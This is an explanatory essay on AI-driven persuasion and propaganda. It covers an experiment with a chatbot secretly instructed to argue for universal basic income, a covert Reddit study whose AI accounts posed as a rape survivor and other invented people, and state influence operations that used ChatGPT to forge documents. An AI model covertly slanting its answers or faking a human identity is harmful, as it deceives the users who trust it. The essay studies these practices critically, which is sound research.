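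The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole stealth group, including people whose chatbot never raised the subject. To estimate the effect on those it reached, the researchers divided by the share reached. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The 60% is higher because it counts any mention.) Suppose the secret instruction could change opinions only through such conversations. In a group of 100 people, the total change is 100 × 0.034 = 3.4 standard deviations, and all of it comes from 51 people. Each of them moved by an average of

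0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations,

or 0.068 with unrounded figures. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. So the lack of exposure explains about a twofold difference between the two kinds of persuasion, and the remaining fivefold difference arose among people who did receive the message. A passing remark about UBI in a chat about household budgets is a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to it. Repeating the remark did not seem to help, either. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third (1.87 versus 0.78), but their opinions moved no further.

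Timing probably accounts for some of the difference. People answered the survey immediately after the overt conversation, whereas a stealth argument might have come weeks before. Among the quarter of participants whose chats had included an opening for such an argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. Membership in this group depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with other experiments in which persuasive effects faded over time.

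A hidden slant can work better when people discuss the subject at length. In a separate test during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to present social media favourably. The instructions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A chatbot owner's influence may therefore depend mainly on whether users bring up the slanted subject themselves.

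### What users noticed

Although the chatbot was restrained, the stealth group rated it as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them than the control group did. The stealth group was also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. Trust in the chatbot did not fall, and neither did the number of messages people sent, though they were paid to keep chatting. Customers who can switch to a rival for free might react more strongly.

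Velez and colleagues conclude that a company must choose between weak persuasion and persuasion that its users will notice. To test whether more forceful persuasion would make replies less appealing, they took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. An AI system that predicts which answers people prefer scored the stealth reply higher than the overt one in 67% of cases.

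Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of participants' conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The payments and suggested topics created more opportunities for persuasion.

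Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion harder. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The researchers changed only the system prompt, while a company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive, or choose slanted sources for its web searches. A company could also bias answers on many subjects at once for years. The experiment did not test lies, because the instruction asked for arguments and did not tell the chatbot to invent facts.

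### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had earlier tried to avoid the problem of participants knowing they are being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that a language model had written them. In some comments, they posed as people such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To personalise some replies, another model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

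Posters on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a short draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. That would be a far larger effect than the UBI experiment found. But people on this forum have already asked for counterarguments and promised to consider them, while a campaign would have to pay for that attention. The researchers also did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. Human commenters choose which posts to answer and may put in little effort.

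The invented identities could also have contributed. Readers can't check a strategic lie such as "I went through this myself." Posing as a human may not matter much on its own, since a chatbot in experiments by Chen and colleagues was no more persuasive when it claimed to be another participant than when it said it was an AI. But a rape survivor's testimony carries more weight than a claim to be another participant.

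The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that OpenAI had managed to study persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers agreed not to publish the results, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the figure of three to six times.

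### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI mostly to make ads. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), advertisers had spent at least $19.7 million by late May on ads made or enhanced with AI. That was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on ads in congressional and gubernatorial races. By early September, the project had found at least 164 such ads, costing just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). These totals are undercounts because the researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI.

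Some campaigns also had AI systems text voters. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, says he is "personally pretty against AI" but used a chatbot so that more voters would feel listened to. Such systems work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots trained to sound like the candidate. It reports that the texting industry is divided over whether these bots will transform campaigning or just add to an annoying medium.

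Few voters seem to have replied. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's figures, reported by CBS News: 1.7% of targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted. The response rate is about twice what Chen and colleagues got with their dollar offer, although they required two messages and the campaign counted a single reply to a text.

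A low response rate shows that few people received the argument, but not how many of those people accepted it. To measure that, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters off its contact list, then survey voters both on and off the list.

### How often people discuss elections with a chatbot

Voters can also start the conversation themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. The share was similar on the service in the UBI experiment, where 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms. In about 0.01% of the Claude conversations, or roughly 25, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

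Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used an earlier set of Anthropic's data, from April and May. About half a percent of US conversations were about politics, the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% produced advice. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

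These shares make political use look rarer than it is. A reader of Free Systems pointed out that the share of conversations is a poor guide to the number of people involved. If the average user has 20 conversations a week and 0.51% of all conversations are about elections, there is about one election conversation a week for every ten users, so up to a tenth of users could have had one that week.

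Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in contests with less publicity, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

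Claude's users may not be typical of chatbot users. In surveys from March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that only about 4% of US adults had used Claude in the previous week.

### Are the real effects small, or only hard to see?

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Study participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trusted source by default, and may not hold their views very strongly. A campaign has none of these advantages. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get people's attention and to shift a view they already hold, and he expects these obstacles to limit helpful uses of AI persuasion as much as harmful ones.

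The UBI experiment supports both of them. Tadepalli's evidence from the midterms is weaker. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, citing a late-October Wesleyan release, and that Republicans spent about 90% of it. He reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if AI were changing minds, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

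But an advertisement made with AI does not answer a viewer's objections, and the experiments that alarmed people were about conversations. Polls would also miss only late persuasion, since October's polls would already count a voter who changed sides in September. The same reasoning would count against advertising of every kind. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) shows that Republicans had the advantage in Senate advertising as a whole, with $267 million to the Democrats' $196 million in the two weeks to 11 October. A four-point polling error can have many causes, and would hide a one-point AI effect in either direction.

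Republicans' wider use of AI doesn't help isolate its effect on voters, because much of that use didn't involve communicating with them. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists using simulated voters to forecast opinion and test advertisements, and using software to scan social media for changes in mood. Tadepalli's remaining evidence is that fake accounts and foreign influence operations rarely find an audience, but that is also weak evidence about chatbots that people choose to consult.

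For those people, the first step of persuasion is already complete. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in the primary for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the city council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced. Nothing suggests that Claude was misleading her, but a chatbot with a hidden aim would have had her full attention while she was undecided and about to vote, so the effect of its argument would have had little time to fade. A reader of Free Systems suggested that information may sway people more when they have looked for it themselves.

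Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If a fifth of a state's voters used one company's chatbot, and the company moved their support for a candidate by 1 percentage point, the candidate's vote share would rise by 0.2 points, too little for any poll to detect. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, a margin of about 0.01 points. However, the 1-point figure comes from a policy that few people had firm opinions about, and even there the true effect may have been zero. The effect would probably be smaller for a choice between two well-known candidates.

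## How does this differ from older propaganda?

Propaganda is organised communication that aims to win people over to a cause. AI mostly changes it by degree, making text cheaper to produce and letting a program answer objections. A chatbot that millions of people consult in private, and whose owner can change its answers, comes closest to a new kind of propaganda. So far, though, investigators have mostly caught propagandists using AI to do familiar work faster.

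### Three older forms

The Nazi government's use of radio is a standard case of mass broadcasting. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government controlled what German stations broadcast and promoted a cheap receiver to enlarge the audience. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared areas with better and worse access to radio. Under the previous governments, which broadcast their own political news, Nazi support had grown more slowly where people could listen. Once Hitler was in office, radio helped his party gain votes and members. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and seem to have backfired in places without one.

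The Soviet Union used foreign newspapers to spread its claim about the origin of AIDS. In July 1983 an Indian newspaper, Patriot, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, suggesting that the US military had made the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Two years later a Soviet weekly repeated the story and cited Patriot as its source. An East German biophysicist, Jakob Segal, supplied a scientific-looking argument, and by 1987 the claim had appeared in dozens of countries.

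The effect of the KGB's campaign is hard to measure. In a survey published in 2005, about a quarter of African Americans agreed that HIV came from a government laboratory. But the US government had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study, so people had reason to suspect this even without the campaign.

The Russian troll accounts of 2016 posted directly to social media instead of going through newspapers. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with close links to the Russian government, paid people to run the accounts, which posed as Americans. According to a 2018 US indictment, the company employed hundreds of people, and by September 2016 its monthly budget, which also covered work aimed at other countries, had passed $1.25 million.

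### What the troll accounts achieved

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, matched surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election. However, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, an average feed contained 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. The median user had none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to favour Donald Trump.

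The researchers compared people's views in April with their views just before the election and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in those views. Among Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, they estimated that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Even the top of that range would be only about 0.16 points across the whole electorate (0.78 × 0.21).

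The study did not assign exposure at random, so it cannot prove that the posts had no effect. It also leaves out Facebook and the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. It could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on nearly every policy question, but it would have missed an effect as small as the 0.034 estimated for the stealth chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

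Domestic campaigns, which can work in the open, also find it hard to change votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero.

One exception is Working America, a group linked to the US labour movement, which ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, using those results to choose whom to visit won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls, experience and intuition. Chatbots could make such trial conversations much cheaper, which may matter more than any improvement in the arguments.

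### The firehose of falsehood

Older propagandists usually tried to tell a consistent story. RAND's *The Russian "firehose of falsehood" propaganda model* (2016) describes how Russian outlets instead put out a large volume of messages through many channels, quickly and repeatedly, with no commitment to truth or consistency. For example, after a missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian officials and media blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet and then a Ukrainian missile.

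RAND, an American research organisation, argued that psychological research supports much of Russia's "firehose" method, even though contradictions ought to damage a source's credibility. For instance, repetition makes a claim feel familiar, and familiar claims seem truer. That explains why the method might work, but it doesn't measure how many people's minds Russia changed.

The chatbots that packed their arguments with factual claims resemble the firehose in that both rely on the number of claims rather than on each one being true. But the firehose spreads its claims over many outlets, while a chatbot gives one person dozens of them in a single argument.

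### Who starts the exchange, and who answers back

A broadcaster or a troll has to reach people who are doing something else. Eady and colleagues found that most users saw the Russian posts by accident, because ordinary accounts they followed had shared them. With a chatbot, the user often starts the exchange and has already decided that the answer is worth reading. That makes chatbots different in kind from trolls, though reference books and family doctors have always had the same advantage. A campaign's bot that texts voters doesn't have it, because the campaign starts the exchange.

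People could reply to objections long before AI. Canvassers and missionaries depend on doing so, and trolls could argue in the comments. Chatbots differ in degree, because they can answer almost any objection immediately and with more facts. How much this adds in the long run is less clear, since most of the advantage of conversations over written messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seemed to wear off within a month.

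### Cost and volume

At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, a campaign pays a human persuader about $4.70 for a 14-minute conversation. A language model can write its side for a few cents and hold thousands of conversations at once. This is a difference of degree, but it is large enough that a small group could now afford personal persuasion on a scale that used to require hundreds of staff. Finding listeners is still expensive. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $2 to $4 for each conversation with their chatbot.

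Propagandists could already publish more text than anyone would read, as the Pravda network did by copying other people's work, so the extra text AI can produce matters less than the number of separate conversations it can hold. Each conversation can respond to a different person's doubts.

### Privacy from rivals and fact-checkers

A conversation with a chatbot leaves no public copy, so a rival candidate or a fact-checker may never find out what the chatbot said. By contrast, anyone could read the newspapers that carried the AIDS story, the US government published rebuttals, and researchers could collect the trolls' posts years later. Like the firehose, a chatbot can also tell two people incompatible stories without either of them seeing the contradiction.

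Door-to-door campaigners have always been able to adapt what they say to each voter in private, but only for as many voters as they could visit. Online advertisers could show different messages to different groups, but they had to write each message in advance, and somebody could save a copy. A chatbot lets a propagandist speak privately to a mass audience with no fixed message, which is close to a difference in kind. Outsiders can still test a chatbot by asking it questions, as The New York Times did with Grok, but these tests become less informative as chatbots adapt their answers to what they remember about each user.

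A commercial chatbot gives a propagandist less privacy than a typewriter, because the company that runs it can read the conversations. OpenAI has learned a good deal about influence operations from what their operators typed into ChatGPT.

### Apparent source and control of the channel

Older propaganda also hid its sponsor. The KGB used an Indian newspaper as cover, and the trolls pretended to be Americans. A chatbot that passes on a planted claim hides the sponsor further, because the user sees a summary from an assistant that seems to have no stake in the matter. A link to the original page may reveal the sponsor, but few people click. The difference is one of degree, but it is important because the user may already trust the assistant.

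Chatbots bring propaganda back towards the broadcasting model, because their owners control both the message and its delivery, as a state radio station does. The Soviet planters needed an editor to print their letter, and the trolls needed Twitter, which eventually removed them.

The owner can also revise the message more easily. After the Soviet police chief Lavrentiy Beria fell from power in 1953, subscribers to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia received replacement pages about the Bering Sea, with instructions to cut out the article about him. The old pages survived wherever somebody ignored the instructions. When someone at xAI edited Grok's system prompt in May 2025, the change reached every user at once, and users had no copy of the earlier version to keep. Publishers could already rewrite reference works, so this too is a difference of degree, in speed and completeness.

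### How propagandists have used AI

An early experiment suggested that language models could already do much of a propagandist's writing. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans about the main claims of six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic after receiving a sentence or two from the original article, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

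| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, from better-written instructions | 52.7% |

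The percentage in the last row is probably too high, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the top articles and to calculate the percentage. Some articles would have ranked highest by luck. The experiment also didn't measure how articles reach readers, since every participant was given one.

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, but in December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from sites such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing outlet. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The published articles sometimes included the model's instructions. One ended with a note that its tone was critical of the US position on the war in Ukraine and cynical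 about NATO.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles the site published before and after it began using AI. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, and it covered a wider range of topics, with more about crime and guns. In an experiment, 880 Americans each read an article about the war in Ukraine from one of the two periods. Articles from both periods persuaded readers, with no clear difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

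The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, so AI may not account for the whole increase. Wack and colleagues think the extra articles mainly served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper. The operation's successes were more than a dozen carefully invented stories planted among these articles. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

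### The campaigns OpenAI exposed in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two newer campaigns. The Russian one ran a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the organisation's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and they wrote much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents meant to look leaked and to write scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fakes spread online, and officials publicly denied at least some of the claims.

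According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), however, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. One report described a fake email, supposedly from Lima's education authority, that told schools to hold events on Ukraine mentioning Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for massacres. Stories matching the report appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

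The people behind the AIDS story would have recognised the method, which used a forged document, an unwitting intermediary and a real grievance, and relied on newspapers to spread the claim. There may also be an institutional link to 2016, because OpenAI found signs of a connection to an organisation that reportedly took over operations from Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who had financed the Internet Research Agency.

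The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. AI probably helped the operators get published, since an editor might well have rejected awkward English.

OpenAI judged that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This conclusion applies best to operations like these, because OpenAI can see only how people use its own products. An operator with a downloaded model could automate far more without the company noticing.

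### Coordinated AI personas

Some researchers expect a much bigger change from coordinated AI personas. Each is a fake person with its own biography and manner, run by a language model, and together they work towards a shared goal without a script. A troll in 2016 had to invent each post or copy one, and the copying helped investigators identify many accounts. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has removed much of this advantage because a model can put the same point in many ways. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an experiment in which 697 people could not tell even GPT-3's tweets from those of real users.

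Personas could also do things that would be too expensive for a troll farm. Each could chat about football in a local group for months before mentioning politics. They could test different messages, track which ones people repeat, and share the best with each other. A person who would ignore one stranger's opinion might take it more seriously if ten apparent neighbours shared it.

Some of this exists already, at least in plans and simulations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents suggest a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, describes a simulation by University of Southern California researchers in which dozens of AI agents, given a simple instruction to support a candidate, worked out by themselves how to coordinate their messages.

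Neither case provides evidence that personas change people's minds. A company's internal documents may exaggerate what its product can do, and simulated users don't have friends, jobs or other things to read. In the closest experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to persuade people by showing that others agreed, and the chatbots did no better than when simply told to persuade. But hearing about a consensus from one chatbot is different from seeing what looks like a crowd, and nobody has tested the effect of such a crowd on real people at scale.

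Other details can also expose an account even when its text is fluent. One of the invented Iranian journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that X showed his account connecting through a West Asian version of its Android app, and Instagram listed it as based in Iran. A large group of personas would need thousands of accounts with convincing histories and locations, which are harder to produce than posts.

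### Is distribution still the bottleneck?

Sceptics reply that distribution and demand were always harder problems than writing. Propagandists still have to get their material in front of people, and those people have to want it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

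Evidence from exposed operations mostly supports the sceptics. Investigators often rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains. A score of 1 means the material stayed in one community or on one platform, and a 6 means it led to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action.

| Operation | How it tried to reach people | Score |
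|---|---|---|
| Five operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 | Mainly social media posts and comments | 2 or lower |
| Iranian operation STORM-2035, 2025 | Posts on X from fake accounts | 1 |
| Russian accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", August 2026 | Social media posts and a supposed expert community | Low 3 |
| Iranian comments, October 2026 | Batches of social media comments | 2 |
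| Iranian fake journalists, October 2026 | Articles in real outlets | 4 |
| Russian front organisation, October 2026 | Unwitting staff, forged documents and the press | 5 |

Typical posts by STORM-2035 received 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI. The Burke Institute's accounts did little better, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes their reach as modest. OpenAI also followed a Russian-linked operation in Africa that used an AI newsreader and whose main X account had 172 followers. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

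That pattern is partly built into the scale, which gives higher scores to stories that news media pick up. The scores measure reach, not persuasion, so a 5 doesn't mean that anyone in Peru or Poland thinks less of Ukraine. The operators' own reports are no better guide. Bot Mutiny notes that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. People on both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Lawfare that collective fear of influence operations has helped draw so many players into the field.

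Audience demand also limits propagandists. Nazi radio worked best where listeners were already antisemitic, and the Russian trolls mostly reached committed Republicans. Coordinated personas might weaken this limit if they could join communities that don't already agree with them, though they would still compete with everything else in the feed. But a campaign can survive many failures. The yacht story needed only a few politicians to repeat it, and an operator can make more attempts when text costs little to produce.

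The bottleneck mainly affects outsiders who have to find an audience. It is much weaker for a company whose chatbot people already consult, or for a government that can give that company orders. Outsiders can get part of this advantage by planting sources for chatbots to repeat, but only if somebody asks a question those sources address.

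## What happens to the wider information ecosystem?

AI systems have added a huge amount of text to the web, and chatbots often get the news wrong. There is much weaker evidence that people in general believe more falsehoods as a result, and in several randomised trials chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate. Most of the errors auditors have found in chatbots' answers look like accidents rather than strategic lies.

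### What contamination would mean

People who say AI is contaminating the information ecosystem may mean that more false claims are reaching the public, that people are getting worse at telling true claims from false ones (an ability researchers call discernment), or that people are losing trust in accurate sources.

A useful measure of what reaches the public would be the share of false claims among the claims people read. An error in a single answer seen by a million people matters more than a huge number of false pages that nobody reads. Counting false pages is therefore a poor measure, because most web pages have hardly any readers.

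Discernment, the gap between how believable people find true and false claims, is easier to measure, but it can stay the same while people believe less of what is true, so belief in true claims needs to be measured separately. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 749 people rated the believability of true and false claims from 1 to 7. Those who had received no briefing on misinformation gave true claims an average of 5.08 and false ones 3.03, a discernment of 2.05 points. If a scandal about AI then led them to rate every claim one point lower, the averages would fall to 4.08 and 2.03, but discernment would still be 2.05.

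Most people have some ability to tell true news from false, which they could lose. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so excessive doubt was a more common weakness than excessive belief.

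### Errors in chatbots' news answers

The largest study of chatbots' news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% contained serious inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts.

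The broadcasters had a stake in the result, because chatbots use their reporting and compete for their audience. The EBU and BBC report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI assistants use their content. The EBU (2025) hoped to repeat the study on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the 2025 figures.

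Newer tests by other groups use different methods. In February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on same-day BBC reports from six regional services. The best chatbots got more than 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers. Their accuracy fell by 11% to 13%, to about four in five, when they had to answer in their own words, as they do in ordinary use.

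In a 2026 test reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support, but they sometimes gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the country. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other audits, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgment, making some conspiracy theories look more respectable.

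NewsGuard's audits come closer to testing strategic lies, because they use false claims that are already spreading online. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots also debunked the claims more often, 65% of the time compared with 51%. Both rates rose because the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

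The rate also varies between audits. With refusals counted as failures, it fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. That audit used only ten claims, so one or two unusually convincing ones could change the rate considerably, and the figures don't show a clear trend.

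None of these audits can show why an answer was false. *New sources of inaccuracy* points out that hallucinations have no motive behind them, whereas much research on misinformation assumes that somebody is trying to communicate something. The distinction matters for society because accidental errors can cancel out. If chatbots overstate a tax rate as often as they understate it, the public's average belief stays about right. A strategic lie pushes everyone's beliefs in the same direction, but an accidental error can do this too if one model gives millions of people the same wrong figure.

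### AI-written pages as sources

In October 2025 Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, published an analysis of 65,000 English-language articles from the Common Crawl archive. An automated detector classified about half of the newest articles, from spring 2025, as mostly written by AI. That share had risen quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then levelled off during 2024.

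Much of this text may be accurate, and little of it seems to reach readers. Graphite found that AI wrote 14% of the articles in Google's search results and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, so search engines and chatbots were filtering out most of the AI-written material.

The filter is probably weakest where there is little else to cite. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Three months later The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. The citations appeared in answers about obscure subjects, such as the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force. The model did not cite Grokipedia on better-known subjects, such as HIV/AIDS, where critics had already found the encyclopedia promoting falsehoods.

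A mistake by Grok, or a slant its owner introduced, could reach users of a rival such as ChatGPT in this way. Someone who then checked ChatGPT's answer against Grok's would find that they agreed, and might mistake one source for two independent ones.

### Models trained on model output

AI-written pages also end up in the training data of later models. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that this could cause "model collapse", in which each generation of models loses some of the variety in the original data.

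When models are trained on text generated by other models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose 1 page in 1,000 mentions a little-known fact, and a model trained on those pages generates 1,000 new ones that mention the fact at the same rate. The chance that none of the new pages mentions it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot recover the fact if it is trained only on the new pages.

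Shumailov and colleagues trained a small Meta model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The output declined much less when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round of training.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that new text on the web joins the old text instead of replacing it. They worked out the consequences for a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data. Let E be its error after training on real data. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, the error after n generations is nE. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

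E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.64E however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is 10E in the first case and no more than 1.55E in the second. The terms shrink because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the whole. Language models in their experiments also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

The reply is convincing about collapse, and models have kept improving since 2024 even as AI-written text has spread. Developers also select their training data instead of taking whatever is online. But both papers measured how well a model fits or predicts data, and a model can become very good at predicting a false claim that thousands of AI-written pages repeat. Adding new data to old data preserves the old falsehoods along with the truths. The greater danger for the information ecosystem is therefore that a planted or accidental error will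 persist after its source is gone, rather than that models will start producing nonsense.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport. Here a person tells the strategic lie, and the AI system doesn't have to produce anything.

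Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation. Participants learned of a scandal, and some then read the politician's denial. The denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but generally not when it was a video.

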